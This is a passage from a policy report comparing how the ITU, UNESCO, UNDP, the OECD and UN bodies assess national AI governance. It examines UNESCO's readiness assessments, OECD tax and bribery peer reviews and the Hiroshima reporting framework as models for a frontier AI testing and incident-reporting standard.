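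China has asked for something nearer to a frontier standard in a different UN forum. In July it submitted a position paper calling for a global system to test and evaluate the cybersecurity risk of large AI models (Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026)). In the same paper, China insists that each country may choose its own path in developing AI. The two positions are compatible if the system rates only models, but they would conflict if an assessor found China's own testing law inadequate.

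Developing countries have mostly asked for influence and practical help. At a Commonwealth meeting alongside the Doha conference, India called for them to take part in setting international telecommunication standards, according to Madhyamam's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026 Begins in Doha* (2026). A year earlier, Egypt led the adoption of a resolution directing the ITU's development arm to provide technical assistance and training, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*.

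The ITU could offer some of that help through the existing index, without waiting for the next Plenipotentiary Conference in 2030. Its resolution on cybersecurity probably allows it to add a few questions about AI. The ITU could ask whether a country's incident-response team accepts reports about AI systems and has an emergency contact at the companies whose models the country uses. It has some practice collecting such information, since it began a second survey of national AI policies and training needs in November 2025. The answers would help it decide which countries to train first, and staff could check an emergency contact by calling it.

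## UNESCO: the AI readiness assessment

UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, already has a questionnaire on AI with about 180 questions and indicators, which it uses in its Readiness Assessment Methodology. Governments in dozens of countries have taken up the methodology, which is based on a text that UNESCO's members adopted. The IMF, the World Bank and the ITU have nothing comparable, though the ITU could add a few questions about AI to its cybersecurity index. However, UNESCO's assessment describes a country's readiness without giving a pass or fail, and the United States is due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026.

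### The 2021 Recommendation

In November 2021, the 193 states that were then members of UNESCO adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It sets out values and principles based on human rights, then lists what governments should do in fields such as data policy, education and the environment. It covers every stage of an AI system's life, including research and development, and safety is one of its principles. It also asks governments to introduce impact assessments that identify the risks of AI systems. But it predates the release of ChatGPT by a year, and it doesn't distinguish frontier models from other AI.

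The Recommendation isn't a treaty, so members don't have to follow it, but UNESCO's constitution obliges them to submit it to their national authorities and report on what they have done. The Recommendation still gives UNESCO a clearer mandate on AI than the IMF has, because UNESCO's members have already agreed that AI's effects on people are part of its work.

The assessment comes from paragraph 49 of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (UNESCO, 2023) quotes that paragraph, which requires UNESCO to develop a method "to assist interested Member States in identifying their status". Participation is therefore voluntary. UNESCO's General Conference, where each member has one vote, could adopt a more demanding recommendation by simple majority, but a binding duty to undergo assessment would need a treaty that each state chose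 to join.

### From request to report

A government can request an assessment, or UNESCO's offices can propose one. UNESCO first seeks support from senior officials, because the researchers will need data from several ministries. It then helps set up a national team, which ideally includes the ministry responsible for AI, other ministries, academics, companies, civil society groups and UNESCO staff.

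An independent consultant or research organisation usually coordinates the work and compiles the material. UNESCO is unclear about who is in charge, since the team supports the consultant in one passage and leads the assessment in another. UNESCO trains the team at a launch event, where the members also agree on a timetable. UNESCO staff can fill in many of the figures beforehand from public databases. At a workshop halfway through, the team looks for gaps in the evidence and can ask senior officials to help with ministries that are slow to share data.

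At a final workshop, the team presents a draft to a wider group and collects comments. This is the closest the process comes to validation. UNESCO then publishes the report online, with a reform plan it draws up in consultation with the government. The country can later ask for another assessment to check its progress.

The IMF sent outsiders to assess Switzerland. In a UNESCO assessment, by contrast, the ministry responsible for AI sits on the team that describes the ministry's own work, and nobody has to check its answers against enforcement records. That would be a serious flaw in a compliance assessment. It matters less when the aim is to help a government plan, and officials may be more willing to carry out reforms they helped write.

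The methodology sets no standard price or duration. The work depends on the available budget, and one consultant may cover several countries. Chile's assessment took about a year and India's about eighteen months.

### What UNESCO asks

The questionnaire begins with five general questions about how the government manages AI. The rest falls into five parts, which UNESCO calls dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples |
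|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Whether the national AI strategy has a budget, whether people can have their personal data deleted, whether public bodies have rules for buying AI |
| Social and cultural | The gap between men and women in internet use, public trust in AI, whether training data exist in indigenous languages |
| Scientific and educational | Research spending, AI publications per person, schools with internet access |
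| Economic | The share of job advertisements that require AI skills, company spending on AI services, high-tech exports |
| Technical and infrastructural | Data centres per person, download speeds, access to electricity |

About a third of the items concern law. When a country has a relevant law or policy, UNESCO usually asks whether anyone has assessed how well it works. This is an improvement on the ITU's index, which gives a country points for having the law. But the team can answer that nobody has assessed the law or policy, and the methodology doesn't require the team to assess it.

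The quality of the figures varies. For cybersecurity, the 2023 methodology refers the team to a score from Comparitech, a consumer technology website, even though the ITU publishes its own index. One measure of AI talent is the number of "grandmasters", the top-ranked competitors, on the data-science website Kaggle. Such figures may help a ministry see roughly where it stands, but they would be hard to defend to a government that had failed an assessment.

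The questions closest to the sample requirement are in the general and legal parts:

| Part of the sample requirement | Closest questions | What the answers would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to require testing before release | Does the AI strategy require impact assessments before deployment in certain fields? Has the country enacted AI regulation or soft law? | Whether the law covers frontier models, and whether an official can delay a release |
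| Serious incidents reported within a fixed time | Is there a law or policy on monitoring AI harms and compensating for them? | Whether developers must report incidents, to whom and how quickly |
| A staffed authority that can check both | Which ministries are responsible for AI, and who is on their teams? Can regulators or courts request information about how an AI system works? | Whether the staff can recognise a weak test, and whether they have ever used their powers |

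The question about access to information is the most useful of these, because an authority can't check a test report if the developer may refuse to hand it over. The question about impact assessments is much less useful. A country could answer yes because its strategy requires hospitals to assess diagnostic software before using it, even if its developers are free to release any model they like.

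In the questionnaire, UNESCO doesn't ask about tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, or about models still in development. It also doesn't ask whether a court appeal would suspend an order to test, which was the problem in the Swiss case. It asks how many data centres a country has per person, but not who rents them.

UNESCO could add these questions quite easily. In September 2026 it launched a new version of the assessment, RAM 2.0, at a forum in Riyadh. The Vietnamese outlet TG&VN reports in *UNESCO giới thiệu ba công cụ mới về đạo đức AI* that the revision makes the tool more practical and pays more attention to women and people with disabilities. These changes make sense for an assessment of AI ethics, but they don't bring it closer to the sample requirement.

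Finding people to judge the answers would be harder. UNESCO has a network of more than 100 experts in over 30 countries who advise governments on AI policy, legislation and training, according to its submission to a UN panel (UNESCO (2025)). It also works with the European Commission and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure to strengthen national bodies that supervise AI. That project addresses the third part of the sample requirement. But advising a regulator on its powers and procedures takes different skills from judging whether a test would have found a dangerous ability.

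### Chile, the first to finish

Chile was the first country to complete the assessment, according to indicelatam.cl, the website of a Latin American AI index. The government worked with UNESCO and the firm Foresight Consultancy, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity. More than 300 people took part in the consultation, including AI experts, civil society representatives and members of the public. UNESCO's *Chile* (2023), the resulting 57-page report, presents the questionnaire findings and then summarises the consultation.

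Most of the findings concern the conditions for using AI. In its announcement of the report, UNESCO praised Chile's fast internet but noted that high-speed fixed networks reached 70 percent in urban areas and only 10 percent in rural ones. Research spending was low, at 0.34 percent of GDP. Among students of science or mathematics, 38 percent of men but only 23 percent of women hoped to work in a technical field at age 30.

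UNESCO recommended that Chile adopt regulatory sandboxes, AI strategies for individual municipalities, and a working group on AI and culture. It also recommended stronger data-protection and cybersecurity laws to deal with "new, more powerful AI models". This was the closest it came to addressing frontier AI, and the aim was to protect Chile from the effects of such models. UNESCO did not propose that Chile be able to require tests of them.

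Chile has since passed a framework law on cybersecurity and created a national agency to oversee public and private institutions. It has also issued a technical standard for open data and relaunched its open data website. UNESCO lists these as steps Chile took after the assessment, but that doesn't establish that the assessment caused them. The government had sent the cybersecurity bill to Congress in March 2022, nine months before UNESCO launched the methodology, so at most the assessment may have added support for the bill.

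The assessment more plausibly influenced Chile's national AI policy, because UNESCO and the government intended it to inform an update of that policy. The government published the update in May 2024 and sent Congress an AI bill at the same time. But ministers had already wanted to revise the policy, so it is unclear how much UNESCO affected the update.

### India, February 2026

India is a more demanding test because it has a large technology industry and its own AI Safety Institute. UNESCO (2026) produced the assessment with the government's IndiaAI Mission, again with support from the McGovern Foundation. The law firm Ikigai Law carried out much of the work. More than 600 people from government, companies, universities and civil society took part, and the researchers also used interviews, focus groups and published documents.

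UNESCO and the IT ministry released the report together at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It credits India with 16 percent of the world's AI talent and more than 86,000 AI patent filings since 2010. It also warns that AI could widen inequality, especially among informal workers, and finds that the government needs to fully review gaps in the law.

Some of the recommendations for India come closer to frontier safety than Chile's did. Hindustan Times' *UNESCO report urges India to review AI risks, environmental impact* describes a proposal for the AI Safety Institute to study risks across the economy and develop a common classification of harms. A repository of AI incidents could support this work by recording real failures. A proposed legal review would cover how the Information Technology Act and the data-protection law apply to AI.

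Even if India did all of this, it would not meet the sample requirement, which would oblige developers to report serious incidents by a deadline. A repository records only the incidents that somebody chooses to submit or that researchers find in the news. The government can impose deadlines on companies. Shortly before the report came out, the IT ministry gave social media companies three hours to remove unlawful material, down from 36.

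The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, called the assessment a "report card" on some of the government's initiatives, although it did not grade India, and said that the IndiaAI Mission could be adjusted in response. If India later creates an incident database, it would be hard to credit UNESCO, because the ministry's own AI governance guidelines had already proposed one in November 2025. The report names the institutions responsible for each reform, so outsiders can at least ask them later what they have done.

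### Why there is no grade

UNESCO says it doesn't aim to rank countries. It treats readiness as changing over time, and its questionnaire has no pass marks or weights. To grade a country, somebody would first have to decide, for example, whether an AI strategy with no budget is a minor or a serious shortcoming. The Basel Committee makes such decisions when it writes essential criteria for banking supervisors.

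UNESCO also has a political reason to avoid grades, since governments volunteer for the assessment and their ministries supply much of the evidence. If weak answers could lead to a published failing grade, some governments would withdraw and others would describe their laws more generously. A club's standard would also apply the same requirement to every country. But at the Riyadh forum, Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, said AI governance should respect each country's culture and priorities without imposing one model on everyone, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

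Researchers who don't need a government's permission can be blunter. The Global Index on Responsible AI scores 135 countries with help from 135 regional experts. In July 2026, the Global Center on AI Governance reported in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* that the average score was roughly 35 out of 100. Where countries had active frameworks for responsible AI, it found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of cases. This index also deals mainly with human rights and public services, but it shows that outsiders can look for implementation without a government's invitation. They could not check tests of unreleased models this way, because the evidence is confidential.

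A government that ignores its UNESCO report faces no formal consequence. UNESCO doesn't lend money, and nothing obliges the country to carry out the reforms or return for a second assessment. The report can still help a ministry that wants more staff or a new law, much as the IMF's findings helped the Swiss regulator.

### The national reports

UNESCO can also follow up on the Recommendation without waiting for a country to volunteer for the readiness assessment. Its constitution requires members to report on what they have done about the recommendations they adopt. The General Conference sets the interval between reports, which is usually four years for recommendations of this kind. Each government describes its own laws and programmes, and UNESCO's staff summarise the reports for the members.

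This duty could be valuable because it applies to states that would never invite a consultant. A club could ask UNESCO's members to add the sample requirement to the form, and every government would then have to state whether it can require tests. But governments would be reporting on themselves, and UNESCO sends nobody to check their answers. It also can't penalise a government that submits nothing.

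UNESCO's broadest figure for progress has a similar weakness. According to Okaz, UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, told the Riyadh forum that 109 member states, with about 85 percent of the world's population, had begun to apply the Recommendation. A government can begin applying it with an ethics committee or a training course and still have no power over AI developers.

### How many countries, and who pays

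Hassan (2026) reports in *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing* that the assessment was under way in 78 countries in September 2026, and Regnér gave the same number. TG&VN counts only 58 countries using the tool, out of 77 that work with UNESCO on AI policy and skills, so the higher figure may include some countries at a very early stage. The best guide to completed work is UNESCO's synthesis of 55 country reports, released at the Riyadh forum.

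This is fast for a programme launched in December 2022. UNESCO could work quickly partly because it asks each country to cooperate but doesn't require proof.

Outside donors pay for most of it. UNESCO describes three main sources:

| Donor | Countries covered |
|---|---|
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | 15, in three rounds |
| Government of Japan | 24, mainly in Africa and small island states |
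| European Commission | 18 |

These donors account for 57 countries if none is counted twice. Their choices help explain why the programme is strongest in places that use AI but don't build frontier models. UNESCO counts 28 assessments in Africa alone. Among other findings, it told the UN panel that Indonesia has a shortage of technology workers, that only a small share of South Africans have basic computer skills, and that Kenya's nine data centres are concentrated in Nairobi. These problems affect far more people in those countries than the lack of a frontier testing law does.

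A donor could pay for a frontier module in the same way. But if members of a club paid for it, they would fund assessments of everyone else while remaining free not to request their own. Countries asked to accept grades would have good reason to object.

### UNDP's assessments

The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which works mainly in developing countries, has a similar tool, the AI Landscape Assessment. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 assessments completed between 2024 and 2026, and lists ten more as under way. UNDP carries them out in response to government demand and its own priorities in each country. Like UNESCO, it doesn't rank the countries or publish a combined score, and it warns that the 26 aren't a representative sample.

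UNESCO assesses how prepared a country is to follow an ethical framework, while UNDP looks at how AI is already entering the country through procurement, software suppliers and public programmes. UNDP sees assessing readiness at that stage mostly as a way to find out which missing skills or institutions are holding a country back, and where it has become dependent on others.

UNDP's approach could be useful for user states. A government might discover that its tax office and its hospitals both rely on one foreign AI model, and that neither would know whom to call if it failed. The assessor could then recommend an office to receive incident warnings. But UNDP has no text on AI comparable to UNESCO's Recommendation, so it would have even less authority than UNESCO to tell a government that it falls short. UNDP says its readiness assessment doesn't seek to impose a single approach.

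Governments can sometimes combine the two. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), for example, starts from the UNESCO Recommendation. Sharing the work spares officials a second round of similar questions, and UNDP's country offices can help put the recommendations into practice. A combined assessment still doesn't measure compliance, because neither method has criteria that a country can fail.

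### The American withdrawal

The Trump administration announced in July 2025 that the United States would leave UNESCO. Its main complaints were anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). Under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year after the notice, so the exit is due on 31 December 2026, as UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) confirms. The administration has given no public sign since September that it intends to reverse the decision.

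UNESCO can probably absorb the loss of American funding. The United States was expected to contribute $75 million in 2025, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The US Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time*, and Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, put the American share at 8 percent of the budget. IGCC's *Here We Go Again* gives a total budget of about $1.4 billion, which would make the share closer to 5 percent. UNESCO has looked for other funding since Trump's first withdrawal in 2017. The readiness assessments are better protected than most of its work because their main donors are Japan, the European Commission and a private foundation, but cuts to UNESCO's permanent staff could still slow them.

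The effect on coverage is far more serious for frontier AI, because the United States has a small share of the world's population but most of its frontier developers. After December, it will have no vote on new UNESCO texts and no duty to report on existing ones. UNESCO offers its readiness assessment to member states, so assessing the United States would need a special arrangement, which neither side has proposed. American companies could still talk to UNESCO through its Business Council for Ethics of AI, but that would not give anyone access to an American regulator's files.

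The United States wasn't a member when UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and is now leaving for the third time. It may well return under another president, as it did in 2003 and 2023, but an institution that assesses countries every few years needs the most important one to stay for more than one round. The Center for Global Development counts UNESCO among 22 international organisations that the United States has left, out of 160 that it reported funding in 2023, so changing UNESCO's AI programme wouldn't be enough to bring it back.

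## The OECD: peer review beyond its own members

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 members, most of them rich democracies. They include the United States but not China, India or the United Arab Emirates. Yet a forum run by the OECD has checked the tax authorities of most countries against a standard that rich countries largely wrote. These reviews are the closest existing case to what a club on frontier AI would need.

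The forum uses peer review, in which officials from some states assess another state with help from a permanent staff. The OECD has used this method for decades, and its reviews of bribery laws are the best example.

### How states review each other's bribery laws

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 requires its parties to criminalize bribing foreign officials to win business. It has more than 40 parties, including a few outside the OECD such as Brazil, but not China. Parties also accept regular reviews by the Working Group on Bribery, to which they all belong. The OECD (2023) describes the current procedure in a monitoring guide.

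The country under review first answers a standard questionnaire and some country-specific questions. Two other states act as lead examiners, and each normally sends two experts. If possible, one of them has a legal system similar to that of the country under review. The experts and OECD staff then spend two to four days in the country, where they meet officials, prosecutors, judges, companies and civil society groups. Government officials may listen to the meetings with people outside government but should not intervene.

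That is a short visit compared with the IMF's three weeks in Switzerland. The examiners partly make up for it by concentrating on real cases and asking, for example, how prosecutors handled a particular allegation and what obstacles they met. An AI examiner could likewise follow one serious incident from the developer's first report to the authority's decision.

OECD staff draft a report with the examiners, and the country can propose corrections. The whole Working Group then debates the draft in three readings and adopts it by "consensus minus one", so the reviewed country can't veto the report or prevent its publication, though it can have its objections recorded in it. The bribery reviews are much stronger on this point than IMF assessments, which a member can keep private. An ally of the reviewed country could still refuse to join the consensus.

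Within two years, the country must report in writing on every recommendation, and the group decides whether the country has implemented each one fully, partially or not at all. The group also reviewed a report from the United States at this stage and adopted its conclusions in October 2022 (OECD (2022)). If a country keeps failing, the group can demand more frequent reports or send a mission to meet its ministers. After confidentially warning the government, it can also warn the public that companies from that country may deserve closer checks, and exporters could lose business as a result.

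The OECD notes that Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, has called this monitoring the "gold standard". *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms* (Jongen 2021) presents peer review as one way to make states comply with such conventions after signing them. But the method depends on governments wanting to keep their promises. In February 2025 Trump paused enforcement of the American law against foreign bribery, and the Justice Department resumed it in June under narrower guidelines. The Working Group could criticise that decision but not reverse it.

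Countries may also withhold information that their own laws protect, or give it only orally. Bribery examiners can work around this because court cases and press reports reveal a good deal. Someone assessing an AI authority would have fewer other sources if a government classified its test reports.

### How the G20 turned a tax standard into a worldwide one

The OECD's tax standard deals with people who hide money abroad. If a tax authority asks another country for information that is "foreseeably relevant" to its work, that country must be able to obtain and send it, even if a bank holds it. The OECD published a model agreement for this in 2002, but many tax havens, which attracted foreign money with low taxes and secrecy, were slow to sign such agreements.

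In April 2009, after the financial crisis, the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China, declared that they stood "ready to deploy sanctions", according to the OECD. The same day, the OECD published a list of countries' progress in adopting the tax standard. Domain-b's *G-20 cracks whip on tax havens; OECD publishes blacklist* (2009) reported that the OECD had blacklisted Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay. Within days, all four had promised to adopt the standard, and the OECD took them off the blacklist.

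According to *The G20 and Tax Havens*, the G20's "toolbox" of possible sanctions included stricter disclosure rules for taxpayers and financial institutions. Governments could also tax payments to an uncooperative jurisdiction (a country, or a territory with its own tax laws) or refuse to let companies deduct them as expenses. These measures frightened small financial centres because their business depended on customers in G20 countries.

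At first, the OECD counted a jurisdiction as having substantially implemented the standard once it had signed 12 agreements. Some havens reached that number partly by signing with each other or with places such as Greenland and the Faroe Islands, where few taxpayers had money in the havens. Assessing compliance with an AI standard by counting laws or agreements would invite the same behaviour.

In September 2009 the G20 backed a programme of peer reviews and threatened countermeasures from March 2010. By then, all 87 jurisdictions covered by the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes had committed to the standard (OECD). The Forum's original members were OECD countries and jurisdictions that had already agreed to the standard, but since the 2009 restructuring all members have participated "on equal footing", according to the Addis Tax Initiative's *OECD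 Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes*. The Forum had 172 members in March 2026, according to the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity-building programme reaches new heights in 2025* (2026), and another OECD page now lists 174.

China joined the Forum and accepted its reviews without joining the OECD. It also had enough influence to protect its own financial centres. The University of Toronto's Global Governance Program noted at the time that the OECD left Hong Kong and Macau off its lists because they were too politically sensitive, although they resembled listed jurisdictions.

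### What the tax reviewers check

The Forum divides the standard into ten elements, which cover whether information exists, whether the tax authority can obtain it, and whether the authority sends it to foreign partners. Since 2016 the Forum has also required information on who really owns a company, drawing on work by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Assessors judge each element twice. The last column of the table below gives a possible AI equivalent.

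| What assessors judge | Possible results | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The law | In place; in place but needs improvement; not in place | Whether developers must report serious incidents within a fixed time |
| Practice | Compliant; largely compliant; partially compliant; non-compliant | Whether reports arrive on time and the authority acts on them |

These judgements lead to one overall rating on the four-step scale. Unlike the ITU's cybersecurity index, the method distinguishes between having a law and applying it.

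The OECD's *Handbook for Second Round Peer Reviews and New Monitoring Processes* (2025) sets out the procedure. Two experts, tax officials or similar public servants from other jurisdictions, work with a coordinator from the Forum's staff and normally examine three years of practice. Before the review begins, the staff ask all members how quickly the jurisdiction under review answered their requests, whether the answers were complete and what difficulties the members had.

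This evidence is valuable because it comes from the authorities that needed the information. A government can't easily claim to cooperate well if 20 partners are still waiting for replies. In AI, states that received a warning late or learned of an incident from the news could report that too. They would know much less about another country's testing, since foreign governments rarely see the results.

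A group of 30 members discusses the draft report, and the whole Forum then adopts it. No single jurisdiction can block a report at either stage, so one ally isn't enough to protect a country. If the Forum fails to adopt a report, it publishes an explanation that names the objectors.

The Forum can also review a jurisdiction that hasn't joined. The stated purpose is to stop jurisdictions from "gaining a competitive advantage by refusing to implement the standard". The Forum first invites the jurisdiction to become a member, which means committing to the standard, accepting a review and paying a fee. If the jurisdiction declines, the Forum can still invite it to take part in the review. If it won't cooperate at all, the assessors write the report from the best information available. The jurisdiction has no say in whether the report is adopted.

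The OECD's *About the Global Forum* lists three non-members among the jurisdictions the Forum assesses, so a jurisdiction that refuses to join gains little protection and loses its voice in the Forum. An AI forum could review non-members' laws and their handling of incident warnings in the same way. Without access to the files, it probably wouldn't learn much about their tests.

### Ratings and reforms

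The Forum assessed 125 jurisdictions in its first round, from 2010 to 2016, and gave 119 of them a final rating. By July 2026, it had fully reviewed 135 in its second round, according to the OECD's *Cook Islands, Namibia and Tanzania receive positive ratings on transparency* (2026). The Forum rated 91 percent of these compliant or largely compliant, 6 percent partially compliant and 3 percent non-compliant.

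Such a high pass rate probably means both that the threat worked and that the standard is fairly easy to meet. Many jurisdictions changed their laws to get a better grade, but a country can comply fully and still attract tax avoiders by legal means. The reviewers have also given failing grades to rich OECD members. In 2013 Luxembourg was one of four jurisdictions that received the worst rating (International Tax Review's *Cyprus and Luxembourg fail compliance tests on information exchange, says OECD forum*), and it improved to largely compliant two years later. The Forum has rated the United States and Japan largely compliant (Orbitax).

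Belize shows how a rating can hurt a country. The Forum rated it partially compliant in 2023, and that October the European Union, which uses the Forum's ratings in compiling its list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, added Belize to the list. The EU removed it in February 2024, after the Forum had agreed to a new review. Belize then reformed its laws and practice, and the Forum raised its rating to largely compliant (OECD's *Global Forum releases new peer reviews on transparency and exchange of information*). The penalty came from the EU, not the Forum, and EU governments could deny tax advantages to companies dealing with Belize.

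The Forum doesn't plan a third full round. Since 2025 it has used self-reported progress and comments from other members to monitor jurisdictions that have finished the second round. It reserves detailed reviews for cases of clear progress or decline. The OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2026) says that 53 members contributed more than 800 comments on the jurisdictions in the first cycle. Of the 405 comments analysed so far, 70 percent expressed overall satisfaction. At the time of the report, the Forum was following 17 stalled recommendations in ten jurisdictions more closely. It can lower a rating if a jurisdiction persistently fails to act, but will raise one only after a detailed review.

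This lighter system might suit AI better than a visit every five years, because members can report a problem soon after it occurs. But the Forum introduced it only after more than a decade of full reviews, when it already had a detailed record for most jurisdictions.

The Forum also monitors a newer standard under which tax authorities send each other data on foreigners' accounts every year without waiting for a request. In 2024 they exchanged information on more than 171 million accounts holding nearly €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2025). Finance ministries can check this data against tax returns, so they can see what they gain from cooperating. An AI authority would find it much harder to show ministers its benefits, because these would be accidents that didn't happen.

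The United States never adopted the newer standard. It collects data on Americans' foreign accounts under its own law and shares less in return, and the G20 has not penalised it. The threats of 2009 worked against small financial centres, but nobody has used them successfully against the United States, the world's largest economy.

### The complaint about rules already written

Developing countries objected that they had joined rules written by others, and that the rules did less for them than for rich countries. Soon after the London summit, the G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates on international finance, criticised it in a policy brief, *The G20 London Summit on Tax Haven Jurisdictions*. The brief called the claim that bank secrecy was over an "overstatement" because the G20 had not adopted automatic exchange. When a tax authority has to request information, it must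 know whom to ask about and have an agreement with the right country, and poorer authorities often had neither.

In 2009 the OECD answered that members and non-members had developed the standard together, and that the G20's finance ministers had endorsed it in 2004 and a UN committee of tax experts in 2008, as reported in BFSB's *OECD Progress Report* (2009). This is only partly convincing, because the non-members that took part were mainly financial centres the OECD had been pressing to change, and a committee of experts doesn't commit UN member governments.

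The later replies are stronger. Developing countries have taken part in the Forum as equals since 2009, and automatic exchange began in 2017. In 2025 the Forum trained more than 20,000 tax officials and directly helped over 110 jurisdictions. More developing countries are also adopting automatic exchange, according to VATupdate's *OECD Strengthening Capacities to Advance Tax Transparency and Mobilise Domestic Resources* (2026).

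But the Forum's members are equal mostly in checking the standards, while the OECD and the G20 still dominate the drafting. Many developing countries have therefore turned to the United Nations, where governments are negotiating a tax convention. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for the convention, calls it the biggest change ever to global tax rules in *UN tax convention* (2025). Negotiators can decide by majority vote and expect results in late 2027, according to an EY analysis reported in Cyprus Mail's *Businesses face rising risks from fragmented tax rules* (2026). The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. So even a standard that spread almost everywhere left enough resentment to produce a rival process. An AI club could reduce that risk by letting later members vote on revisions to the standards as well as on the reviews.

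### The OECD's work on AI

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024, when they had 47 adherents, including the EU. Among other things, they call for AI that is safe, transparent and accountable. The revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The Principles are not binding, and they set no threshold for frontier models or deadline for reporting incidents. An assessor could describe how a country applies them but would find it hard to show that the country had not complied.

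In 2024 the OECD also absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that supports research and practical projects. The partnership had 44 members at the time, including India but not China. The OECD is now developing a policy toolkit with countries outside the partnership. The toolkit may bring in more governments, but as recipients of advice.

The OECD collects information on national policies in its online Policy Navigator, which covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. National contact points can submit entries, and OECD analysts may update them. In May 2026, for example, Cambodia's contact point added the country's UNESCO readiness report, and an analyst updated the entry in July (OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026)). The entry records that Cambodia has no finished national AI strategy but gives no grade. The contact points could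 help the OECD send out an AI questionnaire, since it already knows whom to write to.

The Hiroshima reporting framework is the OECD's closest link to frontier developers. The G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies apply its voluntary code of conduct (G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024)). The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025 (OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). Organisations fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round (OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*). In June 2026 the OECD (2026) introduced a revised version and invited organisations to update their reports every year.

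By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea have each reported twice. Two reports have no name attached but are probably Google's, since EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* includes Google among the participants. The list contains no Chinese organisation and nothing from Meta, xAI or Mistral. Amazon reported in 2025 but not in 2026.

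The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the answers before publication, and that taking part doesn't certify compliance with the code. Its staff do analyse the reports as a set, and found that many organisations were developing better ways to evaluate risks, including tests in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But that finding rests on what the companies chose to write about themselves. The framework also deals with companies, so it gives the OECD no practice in judging whether a government could detect a false answer.

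### What an AI forum on the tax model would need

China could join an AI forum without joining the OECD. The OECD could host the forum as a separate body with its own members and budget, as it does for tax, and the OECD Council could set it up without amending a treaty. The sample requirement would also adapt quite easily to the two-part method of judging law and practice.

China's consent would be harder to win. It belonged to the G20 when the group demanded tax transparency, so it helped make the demand that others then had to meet. The G20 set a small precedent for AI in 2019 when it endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, but those principles imposed no burden on China. China has since taken its proposal for testing AI to the UN, and it would be unlikely to accept reviews under a text that the G7 or the OECD had already finished. It would probably want to help draft the standard and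 choose the reviewers. The Hong Kong and Macau case suggests that it might also demand exceptions, and each one would give the United States a reason to ask for its own.

The American position is no easier, because the United States chairs the G20 in 2026 and its president opposes global regulation of AI. The country has also shown that it can resist the OECD on tax. In January 2026, after the United States threatened retaliation, the countries behind a global minimum tax on large companies exempted American multinationals from two of the tax's main charges.

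Then there is the question of who would punish a failing state. On tax, large economies threatened small ones. In AI, the United States and China have the most to answer for, and they are also the states best able to impose penalties. The possible penalties would work unevenly:

| Penalty for a poor rating | States that might fear it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large markets restrict frontier models from the country | The United States and China | Few governments would give up the best models or risk American retaliation |
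| Chip-producing countries limit exports to its data centres | Host states such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia | The United States controls much of the supply and wouldn't punish itself |
| Governments advise buyers to check its developers more closely | Any state whose companies sell AI abroad | Buyers may ignore the advice if the product is good |
| Other members stop sending it incident warnings | Most states that only use AI | It would leave people less safe and punish states with little influence over developers |

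Advice to buyers looks the most realistic of these, and the bribery group already uses a version of it. Banks, insurers and public agencies could ask for extra evidence before using a model from a country with a poor rating. This would affect American companies only if large customers outside the United States followed the advice, so the EU would probably have to lead, as it did with its tax list.

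The forum would also need examiners. The tax reviews draw on officials who routinely exchange information, and almost every country has such officials. For frontier AI, Britain, Japan or Singapore could lend staff from their AI security institutes, but a few dozen people could not review 170 countries in depth.

Incident reporting would be a more practical place to start, because members could judge each other by the warnings they received. Host states might be among the first to join. In November 2026 the UAE's finance ministry gathered federal and local agencies in Dubai to improve how they handle foreign tax requests. It presented compliance with the OECD's standard as a way to strengthen the country's standing as a reliable partner (WAM's *Ministry of Finance hosts Tax Information Exchange Forum* (2026)). The UAE needs a similar reputation in AI to keep receiving American chips. If chip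 exporters took an AI forum's ratings into account, the UAE would have a strong reason to seek a good rating.

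## The UN General Assembly and Security Council

All 193 UN member states vote in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on subjects such as AI are only recommendations. It has set up two AI bodies, neither of which can assess a state's compliance. The Security Council has 15 members, and the UN Charter obliges every state to carry out its decisions. The Council has twice ordered every country to pass laws, once on weapons materials and once on terrorism, and then checked whether they did.

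### The scientific panel

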